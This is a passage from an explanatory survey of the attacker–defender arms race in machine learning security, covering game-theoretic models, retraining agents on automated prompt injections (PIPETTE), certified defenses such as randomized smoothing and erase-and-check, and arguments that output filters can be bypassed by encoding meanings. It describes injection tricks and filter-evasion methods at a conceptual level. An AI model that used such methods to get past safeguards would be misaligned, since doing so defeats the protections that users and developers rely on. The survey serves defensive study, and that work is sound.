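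Mixing doesn't always help. Suppose the attacker in the filter table also had an attack c that beat either filter 70% of the time. No mixture of A and B could then bring the loss below 0.7, and the defender would do just as well by always running A. Mixing helps only if the defender's filters fail against different attacks, and classifiers with similar training often fail on the same inputs.

One published result describes an equilibrium between a well-known attack and a defense. In *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Pal and Vidal (2020) let the attacker and the defender each add a small change to an image at the same time. The attacker can tailor the change to the image, but the defender has to choose without looking at it. The attacker's best strategy is to push the image straight towards the classifier's decision boundary. The defender does best by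 finding the changes that would rescue the largest share of images and picking one at random. This is a form of randomized smoothing, other forms of which come with mathematical guarantees.

The proof requires that there are only two classes, that the boundary between them is straight near every image, and that both sides know how often each image occurs. Pal and Vidal relax the last condition by showing that the defender can approximate her strategy from a sample of images. On pairs of MNIST digits, the defense raised their approximate measure of accuracy under this attack from 53.3% to 71.2%.

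The defender in this game doesn't need to choose at random, because always making the single best change works equally well. Pinot and colleagues found no equilibrium in fixed choices because their game lets the defender redraw the boundary, which Pal and Vidal's does not. Pal and Vidal's equilibrium may be terrible for the defender. If no change of hers would rescue any image, the attacker wins every time, and neither side has a reason to do anything else.

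### Ten weaknesses and one budget

A defender usually has more than one weakness to cover, and an attacker may need only one. Paarporn and Marden analyse this with a Colonel Blotto game, in which two players divide limited budgets among several contests and whoever commits more to a contest wins it. Neither player should use a fixed division, because an opponent who anticipated it could beat it. In Paarporn and Marden's version, players must stay within budget only on average, which makes the game much easier to solve.

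If each player simply wants to win as many contests as possible, equal budgets give each of them half. The result changes completely if the defender has to win every contest to keep the system secure. Let n be the number of weaknesses, X the defender's budget and Y the attacker's. At equilibrium, the probability that the system stays secure is

- X / (2nY) if X is less than nY
- 1 − nY / (2X) if X is at least nY

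With ten weaknesses and equal budgets, the defender's probability is 1/20, or 0.05. It rises to 0.5 if she has ten times the attacker's budget, and to 0.9 if she has fifty times. To reach 0.99, she would need five hundred times his budget.

The formula is the same as for a single contest against an attacker with ten times as much money. The attacker puts everything he has into one weakness picked at random, while the defender has to give every weakness the same amount, because any that got less would be the obvious target. She draws that amount at random so that he can't just spend slightly more. To stay equally secure, she has to increase her budget in proportion to the number of weaknesses.

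Removing weaknesses is therefore as good as adding money. If a defender with ten times the attacker's budget removes five of the ten weaknesses, her chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the same as if she had doubled her spending.

This result is bleak for defenders, but it assumes that money spent on one weakness does nothing for the others. That is roughly true of ten separate doors but may be much less true of a language model, where one round of training can make many different attacks harder. The formula also assumes that both sides know how many weaknesses there are.

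### When spending settles down

The Blotto budgets are fixed, but in an arms race each side's spending depends on the other's. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson worked out a simple model of this in the 1930s for the military spending of rival nations. Let x be one side's spending and y the other's. Their rates of change are

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's spending. The terms with α and β represent how much the burden of a side's own spending holds it back, and g and h represent grievances or ambitions that would make it spend even if the other side spent nothing. If k, l, g and h are all positive, spending settles when αβ is greater than kl, meaning the burdens outweigh the reactions. Otherwise it grows without limit, or until one side runs out of money.

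A race that settles can still be expensive. When α and β are both 2 and g and h are both 1, each side's spending settles at 1 if k and l are both 1, but at 10 if they are both 1.9. If k and l are both 3, the race never settles.

Richardson's equations describe how nations might behave if they reacted without calculating, so they aren't a guide to what either side ought to do. They can also describe an attacker who gives up and spends less when the defender spends more, a possibility that matters more in computer security than between hostile neighbors. In that case l and kl are both negative, and the race always settles.

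Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, lets both sides calculate. His attacker and defender each choose how much to invest in AI, given what a successful breach is worth to them and what the investment costs. The probability of a breach is

q = q₀H / (q₀H + (1 − q₀)(1 + D))

where q₀ is the probability before either side invests, H is the strength of the attack (1 at the start) and D is the strength of the defense (0 at the start). The attacker's investment raises H, but it also erodes D, because he directs it at whatever defense he finds in place. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount.

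For example, suppose q₀ is 20%. A defense of strength 4 reduces the probability of a breach to 4.8%. If the attacker doubles the attack's strength, the probability rises to 9.1%, or to 14.3% if the same investment also halves the defense's strength. A stronger defense gives the attacker more to erode, so the defender's spending can at first encourage the attacker to spend more.

Bono proves that under certain conditions the race settles into the same outcome wherever it starts. The attacker's investment must bring diminishing returns, and it must not erode the defense too quickly. If the erosion is exponential, for instance, there could be several equilibria. Both sides must also adjust gradually, or they may overshoot. His proof of uniqueness covers only outcomes in which both sides invest, and his proof that the race settles assumes there is no other equilibrium.

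The outcome of the settled race depends on how steep the discount is. If it is shallow, the attacker soon finds that AI attacks are unprofitable and stops investing. If it is steep, both sides keep investing heavily, and the attacker gains more from an extra unit of investment than the defender does. The arms race has then ended in the sense that neither side changes its spending, but the defender would much rather avoid this outcome.

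That proof concerns a single attack surface. For several surfaces, Bono compares how much an extra unit of investment by each side changes the probability of a breach, but he doesn't prove that the race settles. Let R be the attacker's effect divided by the defender's. Suppose R is 0.5 on one surface before either side has invested, which favors the defender. If she has a fixed capacity to process warning signs and must divide it among ten surfaces, R rises to 5. But if everything she learns on one surface also helps her on the other nine, R returns to 0.5. Even if each warning sign is only half as useful on the other surfaces, R is about 0.9.

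Bono says that full sharing completely neutralises the advantage an attacker gets from extra surfaces. This is true of R but not of the total risk. Sharing keeps the defender's money as effective on ten surfaces as on one, which improves on the Blotto result, but each surface can still be breached. If the probability of a breach on each surface is 5%, the probability of at least one breach across ten surfaces is 40%. The paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate any of these quantities from data.

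### Moving often enough that the attacker leaves

In some of these models, the attacker stops investing because it is no longer worthwhile. The game *FlipIt* shows how a defender might bring this about through speed. Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013) designed it to model attackers who take over a machine or steal a password unnoticed. Two players compete for a resource. Either can take control at any moment for a fixed cost, and players find out who was in control only when they move. A player's benefit is the fraction of time in control minus the average cost of moving.

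Suppose a takeover costs the attacker as much as ten hours of control are worth to him. If the defender resets the machine every nine hours, no takeover can last long enough to recover its cost, so the attacker should drop out. Whether this is worthwhile for the defender depends on the cost of a reset. If each reset costs her the value of one hour of control, she gives up about 11% of what permanent control is worth, but if it costs her the value of ten hours, she spends more on resets than control is worth to her.

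van Dijk and colleagues reach the same conclusion. Fast play can drive the attacker out, but it benefits the defender only if her moves cost much less than his. They also work out the equilibrium when both players move at regular intervals from a random starting time. (*BG-FlipIn* (2025) builds on this version because it resembles scheduled checks and persistent attacks.) The player with the higher cost gets a benefit of zero. If the costs are equal, each controls the resource half the time, and both get zero because they spend everything the control is worth on moving.

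If the defender resets on a regular schedule, an attacker who finds out when the last reset took place will strike just after the next one and keep control almost until the one after that. As with the two filters, the defender benefits from being unpredictable. He can randomize the intervals so that the time since the last reset doesn't help the attacker predict the next one. The attacker's best reply is then to move at regular intervals, ignoring what he has learned.

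Computer systems are often easy to reset. A server that runs as a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) is much easier to rebuild from a clean copy than a physical machine. The operator of an AI agent could wipe its memory every night, so that an instruction planted there would last a day at most. But if the instruction came from a web page that the agent reads every morning, wiping the memory wouldn't remove it for long.

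FlipIt also fits only some attackers' goals. Van Dijk and colleagues apply it to attackers who want to stay in control, rather than those with a single mission. A jailbreaker who wants one forbidden answer succeeds as soon as the model gives it. Likewise, if an agent has forwarded someone's email to a stranger, a reset can't retrieve it.

### Why language models don't fit the table

Each of these games settles because its players know all the available options. In the filter table, both sides can list every attack and every filter. An attack on a language model, however, can be almost any text. Since a model accepts only texts up to some maximum length, their number is finite, and von Neumann's theorem still guarantees a mixed equilibrium. But nobody could list all those texts, let alone calculate the right probabilities, so knowing that the equilibrium exists is of little use to a defender.

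The players also have to know their payoffs, which here means how often each attack beats each defense. Static attack sets estimate this badly. A defender who relied on the benchmark's fixed attack would have entered a success rate of 0 in her table for GPT-5 Mini without any added defense. Nasr and colleagues showed that the true rate was at least 0.75, so any probabilities she calculated from that table would be worthless.

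The two sides' payoffs also aren't simply opposites. When a detector such as PIGuard cuts an agent's useful work nearly in half, the defender loses a great deal and the attacker gains nothing he wanted. The defender might reasonably choose a filter that lets more attacks through but interferes less with useful work, and a table that lists only attack success rates would make that choice look like a mistake.

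Secrecy is also harder to keep in practice than in the table. A defender may hide her random choices, but somebody who sees the model's replies can learn about those choices, as the attackers did in experiments by Jain and colleagues.

The assumption that fails most badly is that the set of moves stays the same. Hamm and Mehra's best classifier did well until they gave the attacker a new kind of attack. In the filter table, the attacker's discovery of attack c raises the equilibrium loss from 0.433 to 0.7 with the same filters. The defender will then look for a filter that stops c, and the attacker will look for an attack that beats the new filter. Developers also add moves, often unintentionally, as when they raised input limits and made many-shot jailbreaking possible.

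Both sides can therefore play each table perfectly and still never reach a lasting equilibrium, because the table keeps changing. But game theory does not imply that it must keep changing at the same rate, or that each new attack must do as much damage as the last. The rate and the damage depend on how many serious weaknesses remain to be found and which side finds them first.

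## Can a defender find and fix every weakness?

The most direct way to end an arms race would be to find every weakness and fix it, which would leave the attacker nothing to use. Majumdar and Chavan prove that this can work under certain conditions. In their model, a defender tests her system in rounds and repairs what she finds before the next round. They assume that:

- in every round, testing has at least some fixed chance ε of finding each attack that still works
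- a repair stops the attack it was meant to stop
- later changes don't undo earlier repairs.

If the number of possible attacks is finite, the defender will then eventually stop them all, with probability 1. (Majumdar and Chavan separately work out how much testing and repair is worth paying for.)

The proof is short. An attack survives one round with probability at most 1 − ε, so it survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. If there are N attacks, the probability that at least one survives is no more than the sum of these, N(1 − ε)^t, which is at most Ne^(−εt). To bring this down to some small probability δ, the defender needs

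t ≥ log(N/δ) / ε

rounds, where log is the natural logarithm. With a million attacks, a discovery chance of 0.001 and 99% confidence (δ = 0.01), that comes to 18,421 rounds.

If ε stays fixed, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of attacks, so a billion attacks would take about 25,300 rounds, only 37% more than a million. But keeping ε fixed gets much harder as the number of attacks grows. If testing has a one-in-a-thousand chance per round of finding each open attack, it must find an average of 1,000 attacks in the first round when there are a million, and a million when there are a billion. If a team finds at most one attack per round and there are a million attacks, ε can't be above one in a million, and the formula then gives at least 18.4 million rounds.

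### Fixing one attack or a whole family

The defender can do much better if each repair stops more than one attack. Majumdar and Chavan give an example in which she tries one attack at random in each round and, if it still works, makes a repair that stops only that attack. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks. When k of them still work, she needs 1,000/k rounds on average to find one. Stopping all 1,000 takes about 7,485 rounds on average, of which about 2,300 go to the first 900 attacks and about 5,200 to the last 100.

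Now suppose the 1,000 attacks form ten families of 100, and finding any one attack lets her fix its whole family. She then finishes in about 29 rounds on average, about 250 times sooner than before, even though she is no better at finding attacks.

The repairs don't have to be perfect. If each attempt fixes a family only half the time, and a failed attempt does no damage, the defender needs about 59 rounds. A rare family is a bigger problem. If one of the ten turns up in only one test in a thousand, she will wait 1,000 rounds on average before she can try to fix it.

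For language models, the theorem is useful in practice only if repairs cover whole families of attacks. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^470 different 100-word texts. Even if only a tiny fraction of them are attacks, there are too many to fix one at a time.

### When new attacks keep becoming possible

So far, the list of attacks has been fixed. Majumdar and Chavan also let it grow without limit, as it might if a developer kept raising the maximum length of a conversation. If each attack remains discoverable once it becomes possible, the defender will eventually stop every attack, though some attack may still be open at every moment. For example, suppose the attacks are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and she fixes attack 1 in the first round, attack 2 in the second, and so on forever. She eventually fixes every attack, but at any given time infinitely many remain.

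A product that grows steadily can show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Suppose it gains ten new weaknesses a week, and testing has a 10% chance each week of finding each open one. A weakness then lasts ten weeks on average, so about 100 are open at any time. The defender can halve this number by doubling her chance of finding each weakness or by adding new ones half as fast, but neither change will get it to zero while the product keeps growing.

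Majumdar and Chavan contrast their theorem with a result by Vassilev, who argues that no fixed set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every possible attack. Their theorem lets the defender keep updating her guardrails. This doesn't by itself avoid Vassilev's result, because once she has stopped every attack on a finite list, her guardrails at that moment are a fixed set that stops them all. The two results are compatible only if the list is a small part of what an attacker could try, or if the updates can use kinds of guardrail that Vassilev's argument doesn't cover.

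### Do the conditions hold for language models?

All three conditions are doubtful, though not equally so.

Majumdar and Chavan show that a defender will still find an attack eventually if her chance of finding it falls over time, as long as the chances in successive rounds add up to infinity. If the chance is 1/2 in round 2, 1/3 in round 3, 1/4 in round 4 and so on, the probability that the attack is still open after round n is 1/n, so she will eventually find it. But if the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there is a 50% probability that she never will. The chances could fall too quickly if, for example, a company's testers gradually turned their attention to newer products.

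A company can combine automated tests, human testers and reports of real incidents, so that each method catches some weaknesses the others miss. But a testing tool adds little if testers use it too rarely. Incident reports arrive after the harm has happened, so they may protect the next victim, but Majumdar and Chavan's guarantee doesn't cover the first.

A defender also can't easily tell whether a repair has worked, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. An attack that works one time in ten will fail a single retest 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that an attack works less than 1% of the time, the defender would have to see it fail 299 retests in a row. Even a 1% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can try a few hundred times.

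Repairs must last, and this seems the least likely of the three conditions to hold. Majumdar and Chavan cite research in which further training on new examples disrupted a model's earlier safety training. Similarly, when Hamm and Mehra retrained their digit classifier against a second attack, the first attack worked again.

Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing collection of known attacks and some harmless inputs. Each new version of a filter would have to block all the attacks and let through all the harmless inputs, so a filter that blocked everything would fail. They built a small demonstration in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Testing filters this way is a sensible precaution, and it would have caught the relapse in Hamm and Mehra's classifier. But it doesn't guarantee that a filter will block a reworded version of an old attack. They acknowledge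 that covering a family of attacks would require a precise definition of the family and an argument that the filter stops all of it.

### More attacks, weaker defense

Developers hope that training will supply these broad repairs. They attack their own systems to find weaknesses, a practice called red teaming, and then train the model to resist the attacks that worked. OpenAI, for example, does this with an automated attacker. A model that has learned to resist thousands of attacks might also resist others like them. If so, collecting as many successful attacks as possible seems reasonable.

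He, Wang and colleagues at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm tested this assumption in *PIPETTE* (2026). They used PISmith, the reinforcement-learning attacker mentioned earlier, and a similar tool called RL-Hammer to attack two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B. They ran the attacks on 560 practice tasks and saved every injection that worked.

They then retrained the models on each collection in two ways. In imitation training, the model learns to take the same actions on a contaminated document as it took on the clean one. In reinforcement learning, it gets a reward for completing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

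Finally, they attacked the retrained models on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, using three methods that weren't used in training. One was a fixed attack that imitates chat formatting. The other two, one taken from Nasr and colleagues, were searches that rewrite an injection up to about 250 times. The table shows the share of the 40 tasks hijacked by the most successful of the three methods. Its last column gives results for the researchers' own tool, PIPETTE.

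| | RL-Hammer | PISmith | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-4B:** attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Hijacked after reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Hijacked after imitation training | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| **Llama-8B:** attacks collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Hijacked after reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Hijacked after imitation training | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

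PISmith collected more attacks than RL-Hammer on both models, but in three of the four comparisons, the model trained on PISmith's attacks was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's. The largest gap, 47.5% against 27.5%, was for Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning, but *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) points out that these are only 19 and 11 of 40 tasks.

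The other three gaps are one or two tasks each, and one is in the opposite direction. On Llama-8B, the two collections were also almost the same size, so we can learn little from that comparison about the value of a larger collection. The results are good evidence that collecting more attacks doesn't guarantee a better defense, but much weaker evidence that it makes the defense worse.

The percentages also overstate how often these models would fail on ordinary tasks. The researchers chose the 40 cases because simple attacks on the original Qwen3-4B had already succeeded in them. They describe the result as a stress test and don't present it as an estimate for AgentDojo as a whole.

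They attribute this to the attacking models getting stuck. Once a model finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it can earn its reward by repeating it on task after task. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's inventors had reported that their attacker satisfied the measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes another automated attacker, criticizes wording-based measures for the same reason and recommends counting the distinct techniques that work.

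He and colleagues then tried to measure the techniques. A language model described how each successful injection redirected the agent, and a program condensed the descriptions into a list of recurring techniques. Another language model scored, from 0 to 1, how completely the list explained a new attack. They rebuilt the list as each tool's collection of attacks grew and tested it on the chat-formatting attacks, which neither tool had seen. If a tool had kept finding relevant new techniques, the score for its list should have kept rising. RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B, while PISmith's stagnated or drifted downward early on.

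This fits the explanation, but nobody has checked the judging model against human ratings, and He and colleagues don't claim that a lack of variety is the only cause. Repetition would also more easily explain why thousands of extra attacks didn't help than why they did harm.

In the terms of Majumdar and Chavan's theorem, the tools may have found some families of attacks thousands of times while having almost no chance of finding others. A company's claim to have trained its agent on thousands of successful attacks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many different techniques those attacks used.

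### Rewarding new techniques

PIPETTE gives its attacking model the usual reward for success plus a bonus for successful attacks that the current list of techniques doesn't explain. It updates the list every 25 training steps and keeps the old techniques on it, so the attacker can't get the bonus again by reusing one.

Models trained on PIPETTE's collections were the hardest to hijack in all four settings. After imitation training, Qwen3-4B failed on one of 40 tasks with PIPETTE's collection, compared with five with PISmith's and six with RL-Hammer's. But PIPETTE's collections were also the largest, and its sampling differed from the other tools', so variety may not be the only reason for the better results.

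Training the model to resist attacks also made it worse at ordinary tasks. After imitation training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama-8B completed only 15% of ordinary tasks, down from 40%. Its low hijacking rate is less impressive as a result, because an agent that finishes so few tasks is also less likely to finish an attacker's. After imitation training on PIPETTE's more varied attacks, the model still completed only 30% of ordinary tasks.

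He and colleagues therefore changed the retraining too. Before each action, the agent checks whether the content it has just read contains an instruction and whether the action serves the user's request. During training, it also gets feedback on individual words, based on a comparison of how likely it would be to write each one if told to ignore the injection and if told to obey it. With this method, both models completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before any retraining.

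The full system also did well on larger models. On Qwen3.6-27B, the stronger search succeeded on 70% of the 40 tasks before training and 5% afterwards. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that already had some training against injections, the rate fell from 92.5% to 10%.

These results are impressive, but the attackers may have been too weak. They used a small language model and about 250 attempts per task. He and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the defense, but they gave the two searches no instructions specific to PIPETTE. Such instructions could matter a lot, since the attacks on MELON worked better once the attacking model had a description of the defense.

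PIPETTE also attacks only the original model and then trains it once. He and colleagues acknowledge that this can't reveal weaknesses that appear only after the training. They suspect that a second round would be difficult because the attacker would succeed too rarely to learn from its successes. Such a low success rate may indicate a strong defense, but it could also mean that testing has become much less likely to find any weaknesses that remain.

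### Does ordinary software run out of bugs?

Programmers were finding and fixing security holes long before anyone retrained language models. If a program has a limited number of holes and the repairs are good, people should find new ones less often as it ages. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, found little evidence of this.

In one common model, the rate of discovery is proportional to the number of security holes still undiscovered, so it falls exponentially. Rescorla examined the records of Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and RedHat Linux 7.0, which each had between 39 and 111 known holes. He fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to each record, and neither showed a statistically significant decline in the rate of discovery. He also grouped holes from a wider set of programs by the year in which they entered the software. Of the groups from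 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

This doesn't prove that the supply isn't running out. The samples were small and the data noisy, and Rescorla concludes only that he can't rule out a constant rate of discovery. But a constant rate would undermine much of the case for looking. Publishing a fix also reveals the hole to attackers, who can exploit it on machines whose owners haven't installed the fix yet. Let p be the probability that an attacker would otherwise have found the same hole, C_pub the damage after publication, and C_priv the extra damage while only a few attackers know about it. Rescorla shows that publishing a fix reduces the expected damage only if

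p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If C_priv is a quarter of C_pub, for example, p has to be above 80%. When a program has a practically unlimited number of holes, the chance that an attacker will find the same one is far below 80%.

The calculation is more favorable for a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can update it for everyone at once. A downloaded model is more like ordinary software.

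*Milk or Wine*, a 2006 study of OpenBSD by Ozment and Schechter, found a decline where Rescorla hadn't. OpenBSD is an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. Ozment and Schechter traced 140 holes reported over seven and a half years back to the versions in which they first appeared. Of these, 87 were already present in the first version studied. Developers dealt with 39 of the 87 in the first two and a half years, 33 in the next two and a half, and 15 in the last. Ozment and Schechter report strong statistical evidence that the rate was falling.

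Progress was slow, though. The old vulnerabilities had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, and later versions introduced another 53. Ozment's earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had predicted a faster decline that would start sooner, but the larger data set didn't support that prediction. The reports also don't show how hard people were looking, so some of the decline might reflect fading interest.

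A longer study makes fading interest a less likely explanation for the whole trend. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020 and the Firefox browser from 2011 to 2020. They conclude that both became less vulnerable with time, but that today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code. It seems that developers can slowly remove vulnerabilities from old code while still introducing them in new code.

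Language models lack two advantages that probably helped OpenBSD. A security hole in ordinary software is usually in a particular piece of code, and fixing that code can block every input that exploits the hole. This is the kind of broad repair that takes 29 rounds instead of 7,485. A language model has no such piece of code to fix, so its developer has to retrain it on examples and hope that the training also works against other attacks.

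OpenBSD's developers also kept their old code. At least 61% of the lines in the last version that Ozment and Schechter studied hadn't changed since the first, so years of repairs accumulated in the same code. AI companies often replace a model within months. They can train the new model on the old attacks, but they can't assume that it will resist everything the old one did. Replacing a model also sets attackers back, since the replays by Jain and colleagues suggest that many old attacks will stop working.

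## Can a defense be proved unbreakable?

A team that has defended against every attack it found still doesn't know how many it missed. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018), in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, describe this as having the wrong kind of bound. An engineer who finds n inputs that make a system fail knows that at least n such inputs exist, but for security she needs to know that at most n exist. To end the arms race, they recommend verification, by which they mean a compelling argument that a system won't misbehave under a broad range of circumstances.

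Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, had gone further, writing that only a mechanism proved secure against a broad class of attackers may break the race. They took differential privacy as the example to follow. It is a way of publishing statistics that limits what a reader can learn from them about any one person, no matter what else the reader knows. Their own defense had no such proof. They trained classifiers to put adversarial examples in a separate class, which worked more than 80% of the time on two of three datasets. They concede in a footnote that newer attacks, which take more computation, get past this defense.

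### What cryptographers prove

Cryptography is the best precedent for ending an arms race with a proof. A cryptographer starts by defining exactly what counts as a break. In one common definition, the attacker chooses two messages, receives the encrypted form of one of them, and has to say which one was encrypted. The encryption is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can do noticeably better than guessing, which is right half the time. This definition covers every method the attacker might use, including ones nobody has invented yet, so the defender doesn't have to maintain a list of known attacks.

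Most of these proofs assume that some mathematical problem is hard, such as finding the prime factors of a huge number. The cryptographer proves that anyone who could break the encryption could also solve that problem. The guarantee fails if somebody finds a fast way to solve the problem, and a large enough quantum computer would make factoring fast. The proof also doesn't cover a thief who copies the key or a programmer who makes a mistake.

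An attacker with enough time can always break even good encryption by trying every key. A 128-bit key is one of about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities. A billion computers that each tested a billion keys per second would need about 5.4 trillion years on average to find it, nearly 400 times the age of the universe. Nobody has proved that the standard ciphers have no shortcut, but people have searched for decades without finding a practical one.

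It's hard to do the same for AI systems because nobody can define a break so exactly. The cryptographer's definition involves only messages and probabilities, but there is no formula for whether a picture shows a cat or whether a request is harmful. Researchers have therefore proved narrower claims.

### A guarantee for images

A certified defense is guaranteed to withstand every attack of a stated kind, which for images usually means any change smaller than some distance. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding color values, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

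Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn an ordinary classifier into a certified one as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every color value in each copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the ordinary classifier on all the copies.
3. Answer with the label it gives most often.

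Suppose the classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Then no change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. If σ is 0.5 and the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the points are 2.33 and −2.33, and R is about 1.16.

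The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and the classifier labels 99% of them "cat". The proof works because a small change to the image moves the cloud only a little, so the new cloud mostly overlaps the old one. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier with that 99% share would be worst for the defender. Its boundary is flat and perpendicular to the direction of the attacker's change. Even that classifier labels 91% of the copies "cat" after a change of 0.5 and 63% after a change of 1.0. The share doesn't fall to half until the change reaches 1.16.

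The proof doesn't depend on the classifier's internal structure, so the method works for networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

In practice, a program has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to estimate how often it wins, which left at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Sampling also limits the radius the program can certify. With σ at 0.5, the limit is about 1.9, even if all 100,000 copies get the same label.

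The table gives their results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee out to the given radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These are early figures, from 2019, and don't show what the method can do now. In these tests, more noise made a larger radius possible but also made the pictures harder to recognize. Certifying one image took 110 seconds, although the program could give an answer without a certificate in 0.15 seconds by using only 100 copies.

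Apart from a small chance of sampling error, the 49% accuracy holds against every attack within the radius, including one by somebody who knows everything about the classifier. By contrast, the 47% accuracy that the best defense of 2018 kept on CIFAR-10 was measured only against the best attack that researchers had tried.

The radius is small, though. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 color values. Brightening all of them by 2% of the scale, which a person would hardly notice, moves the picture by about 7.8, nearly seven times the radius of 1.16 in the example. The classifier would probably still recognize the cat, but this isn't guaranteed. Rotating the picture slightly or putting a sticker on the cat can also move it far outside the radius. Goodfellow and colleagues had warned about this limitation a year earlier. A defender can't anticipate every future attack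 when she chooses which neighborhood of an image to verify, and an attacker may find a harmless-looking change outside that neighborhood.

The certificate guarantees only that the label is stable, so a classifier that mistakes a cat for a toaster can have a certificate for "toaster". An attacker can also stop the system from answering. The program abstains when two labels are nearly tied, and Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker can create such a tie with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius. For a car that has to recognize a stop sign, no answer might be almost as bad as a wrong one.

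### A guarantee for prompts

Text has no equally natural measure of distance, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a page. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, measure it by counting the tokens (words or pieces of words) that an attacker adds to a harmful request. Many automated jailbreaks of the time left the request unchanged and added computer-generated gibberish.

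The erase-and-check defense needs a filter that can label a prompt harmful or safe. Suppose an attacker can add up to 20 tokens to the end of a request. The defense runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to 20. If the filter labels any of these 21 versions harmful, the defense blocks the prompt. One of the versions is the original request without the attacker's additions, so if the filter labels that request harmful, adding up to 20 tokens to the end can't get it through.

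The guaranteed detection rate therefore equals the filter's detection rate on plain harmful prompts. A filter built on Llama 2, a language model from Meta, recognized 92% of 520 such prompts, so erase-and-check provably blocks at least 92% of them whatever the attacker adds within the limit. The other 8% may get past the filter with nothing added. A second filter, built on a much smaller model called DistilBERT and trained to detect harmful prompts, recognized all 120 of its test prompts. When this filter was used alone, a gradient method brought its detection rate down to zero by adding only 12 tokens. With erase-and-check, the rate on those prompts provably stays at 100%.

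The running time depends on where the attacker can put tokens. If the attacker can insert one unbroken block anywhere, the number of versions to check grows with the length of the prompt, but the time was still manageable. DistilBERT took 0.3 seconds per prompt for blocks of up to 30 tokens. If the attacker can scatter the tokens, the program has to check every combination of deleted tokens. A prompt of 30 tokens has about 768,000 versions with up to six tokens missing, and a prompt of 100 tokens has about 1.3 billion. In the tests, the average time per prompt rose from 0.3 seconds for two scattered tokens to 4.6 seconds for four and 28 seconds for six.

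More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm, since a safe prompt has to pass all of them. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the Llama 2 filter accepted 97% of safe prompts and DistilBERT accepted 98%. When the erased block could be anywhere in the prompt, Llama 2 became too slow and inaccurate beyond 12 tokens. DistilBERT did better, probably because Kumar and colleagues had trained it on safe prompts with pieces missing.

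Checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions gives up the proof but takes much less computation. In one test, it caught over 90% of the attacked prompts, taking about 0.03 seconds per prompt. But the attack in that test targeted the filter and not the random checking, and defenses that passed their inventors' own tests have a poor record.

The certificate's main weakness is that attackers have little reason to limit themselves to the attacks it covers. Erasing tokens can recover a plain request if the attacker only added tokens to it, but not if they reworded it, translated it, or spread it over several messages. The search method from Nasr and colleagues rewrites its inputs freely. Kumar and colleagues also assume that nobody will try to make a safe prompt look harmful. That is reasonable for jailbreaks, where the sender wants an answer, but less so for an assistant that reads web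 pages, because a stranger could add one alarming sentence to a page to stop the assistant from reading it.

### Arguments that no filter can work

Some researchers have tried to prove that certain defenses must fail. If this were true of all defenses, there would be no point in looking for better certificates.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov et al., 2023) considers filters that judge a model's output by its meaning. A reader could ask the publisher's chatbot, which must not name the murderer, to answer "It will rain tomorrow" if the butler did it and "It will be sunny" if the gardener did. The reader would learn who did it, but the output the filter checks would be only a weather forecast.

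Their proof generalizes this. If a filter permits output x and forbids output y, there is a reversible code that swaps the two, and a user who knows the code can have the model send x to mean y. The filter cannot detect which code the user is using, so to block every output with a forbidden meaning, it must forbid x too. The same argument applies to every other permitted output, so the filter must forbid everything or permit everything.

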